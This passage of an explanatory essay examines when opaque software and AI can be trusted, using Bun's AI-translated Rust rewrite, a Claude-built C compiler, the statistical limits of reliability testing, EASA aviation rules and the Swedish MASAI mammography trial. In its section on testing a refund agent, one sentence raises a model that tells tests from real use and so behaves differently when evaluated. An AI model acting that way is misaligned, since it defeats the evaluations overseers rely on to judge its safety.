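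The stable release, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August, and Willison noticed that its announcement played down the translation. Bun claimed that the release fixed over 2,900 issues, used up to 35 per cent less memory and started 50 per cent faster on Linux. Those figures cover all the work since version 1.3.0, so they don't measure the effect of changing languages. Sumner's benchmarks from July showed speed gains of roughly 2 to 5 per cent. He also reported a memory test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, in which the last Zig version finished with 6,745 megabytes in use and the Rust version with 609.

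The next release came about two weeks later. Its notes, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), list 202 fixed issues and label at least 15 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. For instance, some web requests timed out too early, and some private network addresses stopped working on Macs. The translation may not have caused all of these regressions, because 1.4.0 also added many features. The notes also list crashes and memory faults, including one on Windows where closing a program's input at the wrong moment could corrupt memory. Rust had not removed such faults entirely, and in July about 4 per cent of Bun's Rust code was still in unsafe blocks, partly because Bun depends on libraries in C and C++.

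Critics found a different kind of problem within days of the merge. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a report on Bun's issue tracker about a function that could leave a program pointing at memory that no longer existed. Rust is supposed to prevent this in code that isn't marked unsafe. The function had no such mark, and a proposed fix added it. Commenters disagreed about whether Claude had copied the fault from the Zig code or created it, since a faithful copy can break rules that exist only in Rust. Bun's tests could pass either way, because they checked what the function did when Bun used it, while Rust's guarantee covers every way safe code could use it.

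Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have published a comparison of crash rates or security flaws in the two versions. The public record supports the narrower conclusion that the translation worked well enough for large-scale use and that the developers traced at most dozens of faults to it that its tests had missed.

### A compiler checked against another compiler

Anthropic had tried a related experiment three months earlier, with an older model. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. They produced about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. They had no internet access and no old version to translate.

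The instances had tests, including established suites for C compilers, and the new compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests in most of these suites. It could also compile several large programs, such as the database PostgreSQL. But the instances got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux operating system. Compiling Linux was one enormous test, so they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes.

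Carlini solved this by using GCC, a long-established compiler, as a trusted comparison. His test compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the test recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, to narrow down the fault. Different instances could then repair different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with Claude's compiler, and finding them took further tests on pairs of files.

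The compiler eventually built a working version of Linux for three families of processor, though on ordinary PC processors it needed help. These begin starting up in an old mode for which Linux allows only 32 kilobytes of code. Claude's compiler produced over 60, so it called GCC for that part. Carlini listed other faults:

- Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were still somewhat buggy, and he used GCC's for the demonstration.
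- It could not compile every project and was not ready to replace an ordinary compiler.
- The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

A 99 per cent pass rate is less reassuring for a compiler than it sounds, because a large program uses many features of a language and one wrong translation may break it. Sumner had required every test to pass, and he started from a working program. Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, wrote that the thought of programmers deploying software they had never personally verified was "a real concern".

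### Running the code and repairing it

Both projects suggest that strong tests can justify running code that nobody has read in full. Prisma could see that the leaks had stopped without knowing how Bun managed memory. Repairing such code requires more, because somebody has to find the cause of a fault and change it without damaging anything else. Parnas made the same distinction between running a program and understanding it.

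Sumner kept the translation close to the original so that engineers could repair it. He argued that anyone who understood the Zig code would understand the Rust code too, and published matching passages that look very similar. Bun is a poor example of a program that people maintain without understanding it, because its engineers already knew the old design and the translation preserved much of it. That advantage may shrink as they rewrite the code in a more natural Rust style, unless they learn the new design as they go.

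One could reply that people don't need to understand the code if the AI can repair it. Willison quotes the software entrepreneur Paul Dix, who argued that an AI can keep refining complex software until it works, given proper direction and a way to verify the work. Bun provides some support for this. When its fuzzers find a fault, they send it to Claude, which reproduces it and proposes a repair for people to review. Bun should not crash on any input, so any crash is clearly a fault, and a test can show whether the repair worked.

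Carlini had more trouble, as new features and repairs frequently broke working parts of his compiler as it grew. He added stricter automatic tests, but still could not get the model to fix several of the remaining faults. His compiler shows that a model that can produce a large working program may not be able to keep improving it. It doesn't show what AI systems can repair now, because Sumner used a newer model and had much more to test against. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, examined Carlini's compiler in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). In Willison's summary, Lattner thought that automating the writing of code made design and stewardship more important.

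Some repairs also require a decision about what the program ought to do. When Bun opens an encrypted connection, it checks that the other computer's certificate carries the right name. Until version 1.4.1, its "fetch" function could take that name from the request's Host header, which some applications fill with text from their users. One part of Node.js, the older program that Bun imitates, does the same, while Node's own "fetch" uses the web address. Version 1.4.1 changed Bun's behaviour, which Sumner's release notes called an insecure default. A test could enforce either choice, but somebody first had to understand why the old one was dangerous.

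An AI might see that too, and the argument doesn't require the understanding to be human. But if people leave such decisions to an AI, they need evidence that it makes them well, and Bun's test suite wasn't designed to measure that. Wardley's worry about delegating comprehension applies more to these decisions than to running the program. The team has people review Claude's proposed repairs, which keeps some of that comprehension with them if they have time to understand what they approve.

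## Flight software and the limits of testing

Bun's developers could release a program with undiscovered faults and repair them as users reported them, but engineers who write the software that steers an airliner cannot. The strictest aviation targets allow that software about a one in a billion (10^-9) chance of failing during a flight. No practical amount of testing can show that a program meets such a target, even if its programmers understand every line.

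### How long the test would take

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out how long testing would take, starting with black-box testing.

Software doesn't wear out, and a program that handles an input wrongly will normally do so every time. Its failures can still be treated as random because nobody knows when a flight will produce an input that triggers a fault. Butler and Finelli assumed that every input has the same probability p of causing a failure. The probability of at least one failure in n inputs is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. A flight-control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour flight. To keep the probability of failure for the flight down to 10^-9, p has to be about 2.8 × 10^-15.

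With p so small and n so large, the probability of failure within t hours is very nearly 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the mean time to failure. Setting this to 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight gives m = 10 / −ln(1 − 10^-9), or about 10^10 hours. To measure m directly, testers have to wait for at least one failure. Running k copies at once divides the expected wait by k.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
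|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems. A single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the mean time to failure, so a proper test would take longer still.

Computing has become much cheaper since 1993. If testers simulated 10,000 copies at a hundred times normal speed, they could expect a failure in a little over a year. But the simulator would have to reproduce every dangerous combination of weather, broken sensors and pilot error about as often as it occurs in real flights, including combinations that nobody has seen yet. The testers would also need a way to judge whether each output was correct.

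The result applies to systems that handle inputs quickly and must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait would be 16 days.

Repairing faults along the way doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than one in a thousand after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites IBM data showing why progress slows. About a third of the faults in IBM's products were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of use. A repair may also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood's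 cautious advice is to treat the repaired program as new and start counting again.

### Trials without a failure

Testing can support more modest claims. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 0.9999^n chance of passing n independent trials without a failure, which drops to 5 per cent at about 30,000 trials. If a program passes 30,000 trials, its testers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below one in 10,000.

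The general rule for the number of trials is to divide 3 by the failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give 4.6 instead of 3 for 99 per cent confidence. The trials must come from the conditions in which people will use the program.

The software that helps protect the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was originally meant to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, experts who reviewed the tests, the development process and an analysis of the code agreed that the evidence supported only one failure in 1,000. A reassessment of the rest of the plant showed that this was enough. After the plant was licensed, testers ran a test of about 46,000 demands, the number needed for 99 per cent confidence in the stricter figure.

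The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions. Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refunds and accepts one wrong refund in 10,000. At 500 requests a day, it would take 60 days to collect the 30,000 requests needed for a test that allows no errors. At two minutes per request, a clerk would need 1,000 hours to check them. A test designed to allow one wrong refund would need about 47,000 requests. These numbers would be the same even if the shop understood the agent perfectly.

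An agent is more likely to make a mistake on a longer task. If a job takes 1,000 actions and each has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, almost one job in ten will contain a mistake. To reduce that to one job in 10,000, the agent can make only about one mistake in ten million actions.

The shop's conclusion also depends on several conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood set out for software in general:

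- The clerk has to catch every wrong refund. If some look correct, the count is too low.
- Each trial has to be independent. An agent that remembers earlier customers may carry a mistake from one case to the next.
- The failure rate has to stay constant, which it may not do if the provider updates the model.
- Future requests have to resemble the test requests. A test in March may say little about the returns that follow Christmas, or about customers who have learned which story gets them a refund.

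A model that can tell a test from real use may break the last condition even if the requests themselves look the same.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit with a different argument, also in 1993. If someone starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and a system then runs for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For the chance of failure in the next ten hours to be one in a billion, T has to be about 10^10 hours, the same as Butler and Finelli's figure. Someone with good reason to expect a low failure rate could claim more, but the claim would then depend much more on that reason than on the test.

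### Three programs that vote

Engineers protect aircraft against broken hardware by installing spares, because three computers with separate power supplies are unlikely to break at the same moment. One could try the same with software by having three teams write the same program and using the majority answer, so that the system is wrong only when at least two versions are wrong together.

If the versions fail independently, each with probability p, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about 3p². With p at one in a million, that is 3 in a trillion. A system that runs once a second would then have about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Each version would need only a feasible amount of testing, because the system's much lower failure rate could be calculated from the versions' rates.

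Butler and Finelli also show that nobody can justify the multiplication. If the failures are not independent, the same three versions' chance of failing in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. Testing for independence runs into the original problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together only about once in three billion hours. Yet testers who ran the system for a hundred years would most likely see no joint failure, and could wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

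John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that versions fail independently, using programs unreliable enough to fail during testing. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, so if the assumption held, two typical versions should both have failed on about one input in two million. Joint failures were much more common than that. Littlewood's explanation is that programmers tend to make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Having several versions does make a system more reliable, but nobody can predict by how much.

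There is even less reason to assume that three copies of one language model make errors independently when they vote, and the same applies to the Claude instances that reviewed each other's work on Bun.

Butler and Finelli introduced this part of their argument as the case where software is no longer a black box. By internal structure they meant the arrangement of software versions and voter, and their result is about estimating failure rates from a model of that arrangement. They did not claim that an engineer learns nothing from reading the code or proving something about it. They did argue that no experiment could establish whether proof or voting works better at the highest levels of reliability, so anyone choosing between them would need other grounds.

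### Software called "proven in use"

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a common case in which a company wants to use an existing operating system for a critical task and cites its record of 100 million hours without a failure. Under the simple rule, that record would support a failure rate of about 3 per 100 million hours.

They say that this approach generally won't work, because the record applies only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. One of their examples is software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's records leave this mode out because it has nothing to do with normal operation. A new customer whose equipment sometimes produces that combination will see the software fail, although every other input is the same as before.

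A modest claim about the failure rate does not require identical inputs. If each use is independent and no more than one future input in a million is of an unfamiliar kind, those inputs can add at most one in a million to the failure rate. That hardly matters to the shop with the refunds, but it matters a great deal to someone claiming a failure rate of one in 100 million. The calculation also understates the risk from the maintenance mode, because a single input can cause a long series of failures.

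The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is probably the best-known failure of this sort. Its guidance software reused code that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, so one value became too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way. The rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after lift-off. The code was readable, and engineers had deliberately left that value unprotected because they knew it could not grow so large on Ariane 4. Nobody had properly checked whether this was also true of Ariane 5.

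Ladkin and Littlewood think that evaluators usually need to know something about a program's design as well as its record, but that knowing the design is rarely if ever enough. Someone who knew the code could have warned the customer about the maintenance mode. In another of their examples, developers had deliberately tried to avoid relying on GPS signals, and they assured assessors that their software did not depend on them. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. This black-box test exposed a false belief that the developers held despite having access to their own program.

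### Proof without explanation

Testers would not need statistics if they could try every possible input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) estimates that a modest computer with 32 processor cores could do this within a day for a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, which have about 134 million combinations. A program that takes several precise measurements has far too many possible inputs to test this way. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a given range, can sometimes cover them all.

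In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University applied it to neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system uses the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, along with a few other quantities. It advises a weak or strong turn left or right, or reports no conflict. An earlier design stored its scores for each piece of advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers had trained 45 small networks, which together took up less than three megabytes, to imitate the table.

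Each network had 300 internal units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once each unit is fixed as either passing its number on or giving zero, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, which makes proofs possible. For example, suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1, computes h = max(0, x), and outputs 2h − x. To prove that the output never exceeds 1, one looks for an input that breaks this rule. If x is negative or zero, h is 0 and the output is −x, which is at most 1. If x is positive, h equals x and the output is x, which is also at most 1, so checking two cases proves the rule for infinitely many inputs.

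With 300 units there could be 2^300 cases, far too many to check separately. Katz and colleagues wrote a solver that put off dividing the problem into cases for as long as possible and ruled out large groups of cases together. One property they checked was that the network never outputs "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated distances and speeds. They proved most of the properties they tried. In other cases the solver ran out of time or found an input for which a network violated the property.

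The method was white-box, since the solver used every weight in the network, but the proofs didn't explain what any particular unit did or why a network produced a weak left turn rather than a strong one. They did show that a certain dangerous answer would never appear within the stated range, which no number of successful trials could have established.

Such proofs cover only the properties that somebody thought to state. They don't account for a faulty sensor that reports the wrong distance, or show whether the drone turns quickly enough. A solver may also use exact numbers, while the computer on board rounds them. In 2000, before anyone applied the method to these networks, Littlewood wrote more generally that a proof can contain errors and that the specification may not describe what the engineers needed.

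Network size also limits formal verification. Each ACAS Xu network had about 13,000 parameters. By 2025 the leading tools could handle some image classifiers with millions, usually to prove a narrow property, such as that no pixel change below a certain size will alter the label of one picture. A language model with a trillion parameters is still far beyond them in 2026. Faster solvers would not solve the whole problem, because someone has to state the property exactly. Nobody has defined "gives sound advice about a family quarrel" as precisely as angles and speeds define "straight ahead and approaching".

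One way round the problem of size is to prove something about a simpler backup system. Sizewell B's main protection system ran on about 100,000 lines of code, with a much simpler hard-wired system behind it. Littlewood imagines a main system that fails once in 10,000 demands and a backup with a one in 100 chance of containing any flaw. He assumes the worst, that a flawed backup fails whenever the main system does. If the existence of a flaw in the backup is independent of the main system's failures, the two together fail once in a million demands. He finds this kind of independence more plausible than the kind Knight and Leveson disproved, because it doesn't require two complicated programs to fail on different inputs. The calculation would be the same if the main system were an opaque network, provided the backup could handle the same emergencies.

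### What European regulators ask for

Airliners do fly on software, so the authorities must accept some evidence other than test statistics. The industry's 1992 guidelines, which Littlewood quotes, set no numerical target for software errors because the people who wrote them had no confidence in the methods for estimating such errors. The guidelines instead describe a process, called development assurance, in which engineers write detailed requirements, connect each piece of code to a requirement, and check the work at each stage. Littlewood objected that nobody had shown that a good process is enough to reach one failure in a billion hours. He accepted that the safety records of recent airliners had borne out the claims made for them, but pointed out that this evidence becomes available only after people have flown in them.

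A neural network doesn't fit this process, because engineers can't trace any single weight to a requirement that it carries out. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) faced this problem when companies proposed putting neural networks in aircraft. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) requires applicants to meet a list of objectives written for machine learning. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) expanded the list.

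The main replacement for tracing code to requirements is what EASA calls learning assurance. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs well enough on inputs that were not in its training data. They first state the conditions in which the component must work. For a camera that helps a pilot land, these might include the types of runway, the weather and the height of the sun. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), these conditions also guide the choice of training data, which must represent them properly.

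*CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that was developing neural-network landing guidance, draws the development process as a W. Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, which goes down from requirements to the finished component and back up through the tests. The W has a second dip because developers check the training before they put the model on the aircraft's computer, and then check the model again as it runs there, along with the data and the learning process.

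These checks address the weakness of proven-in-use arguments by requiring developers to say where their evidence applies, but they can't remove the limit on testing that Butler and Finelli calculated. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, the agency will not at first accept models trained on labelled examples in components at the two highest levels of criticality, where a failure could be catastrophic or close to it. EASA explains that it has little operating experience with the new guidance and that there is no agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives.

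Opacity does restrict the use of neural networks in flight software. Developers of conventional software can't prove its failure rate by testing either, but they can trace every requirement to the code. Developers of a neural network can't do this, and at the highest assurance levels they don't yet have an accepted substitute. For a refund agent, by contrast, 30,000 checked requests could make up for the missing explanation.

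EASA also asks for explanations. Under its rules, engineers and accident investigators need detailed information about how a model produces its results, while a pilot in the cockpit needs an explanation that can be understood in the time available. The agency wants developers to open the black box "as much as practicable". It accepts that this may not be enough, in which case it requires them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

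The rules are still developing. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, lists detailed specifications proposed in November 2025 and a third version of the guidance proposed in June 2026. The new version also covers systems that act with little or no human supervision, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to go to systems that warn that an aircraft may run off the end of the runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

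The conference paper also covers AI tools used by approved aviation organisations. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

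## An AI mammogram reader tested in a randomised trial

Breast screening fails often enough for researchers to count the failures. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), yet about a quarter of cancers are found only later, in women whose results were clear. A trial with tens of thousands of women can therefore show whether a new way of reading mammograms is better or worse. No practical trial could do the same for flight software with a target of one failure in a billion.

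Swedish researchers tested Transpara, an AI mammogram reader from ScreenPoint Medical, in a randomised trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Transpara uses convolutional neural networks, a common type of network for analysing images, and is opaque to the radiologists who work with it.

### One radiologist or two

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to one of two groups. The programme invites women aged 40 to 74 every 18 months or two years, depending on their age. The median age in the trial was about 54.

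In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other group, Transpara first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. According to Lund University, where several of the researchers work, the software also marked suspicious findings on the images.

*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes the steps in an earlier version of Transpara. One set of networks looked for specks of calcium and another for lumps in soft tissue. The software gave each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100 and marked the regions above a threshold. The most suspicious region determined a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination. Radiologists can follow how the software used these scores, but they can't tell why it scored one region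 higher than another.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. It decided whether a second radiologist was needed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. If ordinary screening takes 200 readings for every 100 women, a 44 per cent cut leaves 112, so about one woman in eight had a second reading.

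### What the trial found

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of these cancers were visible on the mammogram but radiologists overlooked them, while others grew afterwards. Gommers and colleagues chose the rate of interval cancers as their main outcome. The table combines their rates with the counts in The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

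| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity: share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whose result was clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

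The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20 per cent. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The AI group narrowly passed, because the upper end of the interval was just under 1.20.

The AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, which news reports described as a reduction, but a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance. The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of 18 per cent, or about three more interval cancers for every 10,000 women. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than two centimetres (38 against 48) or of a faster-growing type (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present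 these numbers only as description.

The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers is stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. This difference was just short of statistical significance. It grew in the full trial, and the increase in sensitivity was significant.

Detecting more cancers is a benefit only if those cancers would have caused harm. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the additional cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening, these two numbers should have been about equal. Unless the groups differed by chance, most of the additional cancers would have surfaced at the next screening or later, or never.

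Finding a cancer years early may save a woman's life. But some cancers would never have troubled her, and finding one of these, which doctors call overdiagnosis, can lead to needless treatment. The European panel thought the trial showed a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up will provide better evidence. Overdiagnosis can also inflate sensitivity. If the radiologists in the control group had found 65 more cancers, all harmless, their sensitivity would have risen from 73.8 to 77.9 per cent without preventing any interval cancers.

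### This version, this workflow, these women

The Swedish trial gives a screening programme good grounds to adopt its method, in which one radiologist reads the examinations that Transpara scores as low or intermediate risk. The programme can expect to find more cancers with much less work and at most slightly more interval cancers. The researchers compared what happened to the women, so nobody needed to know how the networks work to reach this conclusion.

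The conclusion applies to the version of Transpara that the trial used. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, two years after the last women joined the trial, so the trial can't have tested it. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the new version has a different architecture, and the company trained it on data from more manufacturers and clinics. It may well be better, but a programme that installs it still needs evidence that it is at least as good.

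The trial measured the software and the radiologists together, so it did not show how Transpara would perform alone. Jessie Gommers said in a statement that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different use of AI, in a study called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's results. The AI acted as a third reader, and radiologists met to discuss any examination it scored above a certain risk level. ScreenTrustCAD added a reader, while MASAI usually removed one, so success in one is weak evidence for the other.

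The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* lists further limits the researchers acknowledged. The trial took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Most of them had presumably learned to read mammograms without AI. Radiologists who train with AI from the start may be worse at noticing what it misses. If so, the trial's results will become less relevant as the older radiologists retire.

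*Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* covers women who attended one Australian screening service for the first time in 2017. For technical reasons, Transpara could not score 296 of the 7,829 examinations, including those of five women with cancer. A clinic that copies the Swedish workflow therefore needs a rule for examinations without a score, such as sending them to two radiologists. The Australian radiologists had called back nearly 10 per cent of the women for further tests, compared with about 2 per cent in the Swedish trial. First screenings usually lead to more recalls, but a gap this large suggests that a programme should measure its own results rather than assume they will match Sweden's.

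Kalyan Sivasailam, who heads an Indian company that makes AI for radiology, made the same point about India. He told reporters that image quality differs dramatically between a leading hospital in Mumbai and a district hospital in rural Bihar. An AI system would have to be shown to work on the mix of equipment that Indian clinics have.

### Aspirin and lithium

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended reliance on opaque medical systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argued that medical decisions are already opaque more often than critics of AI realise. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and are still uncertain why it works.

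London argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete and precarious, as it often is in medicine, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and check its accuracy. He credited this idea to Aristotle. If doctors choose a less accurate system because they can understand it, some patients will get worse care, and London thought only a definite benefit could offset that harm. He called a blanket preference for simpler models without such a benefit "a lethal prejudice".

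Anyone who accepts lithium on the evidence of trials can't reject an AI system merely because nobody knows its mechanism. But trials of aspirin remain relevant partly because today's tablets contain the same substance as the ones tested, whereas updates change an AI system, and its results also depend on the machines that supply its images.

Software is easier to keep fixed than a drug in one respect, since a copy of a network has exactly the same weights as the original. But companies want to improve their products, and customers want the improvements. Regulators could treat each new version like a new drug and require another trial, but MASAI took almost five years from the first screening to the final results, and Transpara had changed by then.

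Testing a new version can be much quicker, however. Researchers can run new software on last year's mammograms and compare its scores with the cancers that doctors later diagnosed. The study of Transpara's versions did this with versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same examinations. Such a comparison can show whether the new version ranks known cancers lower than the old one did, but not how radiologists would have responded to different marks. A large change in the software or the workflow may therefore still justify a new trial.

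A drug's effectiveness also depends on conditions that can change. Penicillin is the same molecule it was in the 1940s, but it no longer works against many bacteria that have evolved resistance. Evidence about a drug can therefore become outdated through something like distribution shift, so doctors monitor results. Clinics can monitor an AI reader too, although interval cancers may take two years to appear.

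Understanding a mechanism can reveal a risk before a trial does. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives an example from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers used an AI system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help. It picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Other scientists pointed out that baricitinib blocks signals the body uses to fight viruses, so it might endanger patients with weak immune systems. They could say this before any trial had shown such harm, and without needing to understand the AI, because they understood the drug.

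A similar understanding of a mammogram reader might help a clinic that uses a different machine. If researchers knew that the network relied on a texture that only one manufacturer's machines produce, they could predict that it would fail on other manufacturers' machines. A test on local images could also reveal this problem, but only after someone had collected enough cases with known outcomes.

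### What radiologists do with the output

A tablet works the same way whether or not the prescribing doctor was convinced by the evidence, but an AI reader helps a patient only if somebody responds well to its output. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard base their reply to London on this difference in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. They accept that opaque systems could bring substantial benefits, but deny that the more accurate system is always better for patients.

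One of their reasons is algorithm aversion, a finding from psychology that people sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This is more common among experts, among people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and among people to whom it seems opaque. Suppose an opaque system would be right 95 per cent of the time and an interpretable one 92 per cent. If doctors ignore the first and follow the second, patients may do better with the less accurate system.

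Hatherley and colleagues add that designers have a reason to build interpretable systems even if doctors' preference for them is irrational, since a system that doctors refuse to use helps nobody. They also question whether patients have to give up accuracy to get interpretability, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She argues that simpler models often perform as well as deep networks, especially on structured data such as medical records. She also points to studies of image recognition in which researchers made networks more interpretable with little loss of accuracy. If she is right, London's dilemma arises less often than he supposed.

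MASAI addresses part of this objection. Its results include the effects of radiologists ignoring correct marks and trusting wrong ones, so it tested what Hatherley and colleagues said accuracy alone could not show. The radiologists found more cancers with the opaque system than without it. But no group used an interpretable reader, so the results can't show whether one would have done better. Interval cancers are also a substitute for the outcomes that matter most, which are deaths and harsh treatment.

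### What a doctor can tell the patient

Another objection to London concerns what doctors owe their patients. Explaining a diagnosis may help a frightened patient accept it, and explaining a treatment can help the patient choose it and keep taking it despite side effects. If an opaque system makes the recommendation, the doctor may be unable to give these explanations, however accurate the system is.

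On this view, lithium is a poor comparison. The doctor may not know why lithium works but does know why this patient should take it. The patient has unstable moods, the trials included people of a similar age, and a certain share of them improved. An opaque recommendation might come with none of these reasons. If this objection is right, doctors can justifiably use such a system mainly when they can confirm its suggestion themselves, as a writer can with a spellchecker, or when the patient is so ill that there is little to lose.

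Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, think instead that a doctor's duty is to explain what the possible treatments would mean for the patient, which doesn't require explaining the algorithm. If a system offers only one treatment and ignores what the patient values, the fault is the lack of choice, and a transparent system could have the same fault. They also point out that doctors take responsibility for MRI scans without fully understanding the scanner. The comparison is imperfect, because a doctor who reads a scan can point to the tumour on the image, while an opaque system may give only a verdict.

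When radiologists in MASAI called a woman back, they could usually show her the suspicious area, and further tests established whether she had cancer. This is close to the spellchecker case. It is different for a woman whose low score meant that only one radiologist read her mammogram, because the AI had replaced the second radiologist, who might have confirmed the decision. If she asks why one reading was enough, her doctor can tell her about her score and how women in the trial fared, which are the same kind of reasons a doctor has for prescribing lithium. The objection has more force against a system that recommends chemotherapy and can't show what in the patient's records led to the recommendation.

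### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán of Delft University of Technology defends computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency. It builds on reliabilism, an older theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. For example, someone with good eyesight can justifiably believe there is a tree ahead without knowing how the eye works.

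Durán first developed the account for computer simulations with Nico Formanek, then applied it to medicine with Karin Jongsma. Formally, the claim is that the next results of a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process whose first results were right by luck. For example, a coin that happened to pick the winners of five tennis matches still has only an even chance of picking the winner of the sixth.

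This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't help anyone to tell a reliable system from a lucky one. For that, Durán and Jongsma use what they call reliability indicators, and they take four from the earlier work:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare a system's results with known solutions (verification) and with data from the real world (validation). For a mammogram reader, they could compare its scores with the diagnoses that doctors later confirmed.
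- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result depends on some accidental feature of the model, for example by changing the model slightly and seeing if the result survives.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Methods that worked before deserve more confidence than those that failed. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
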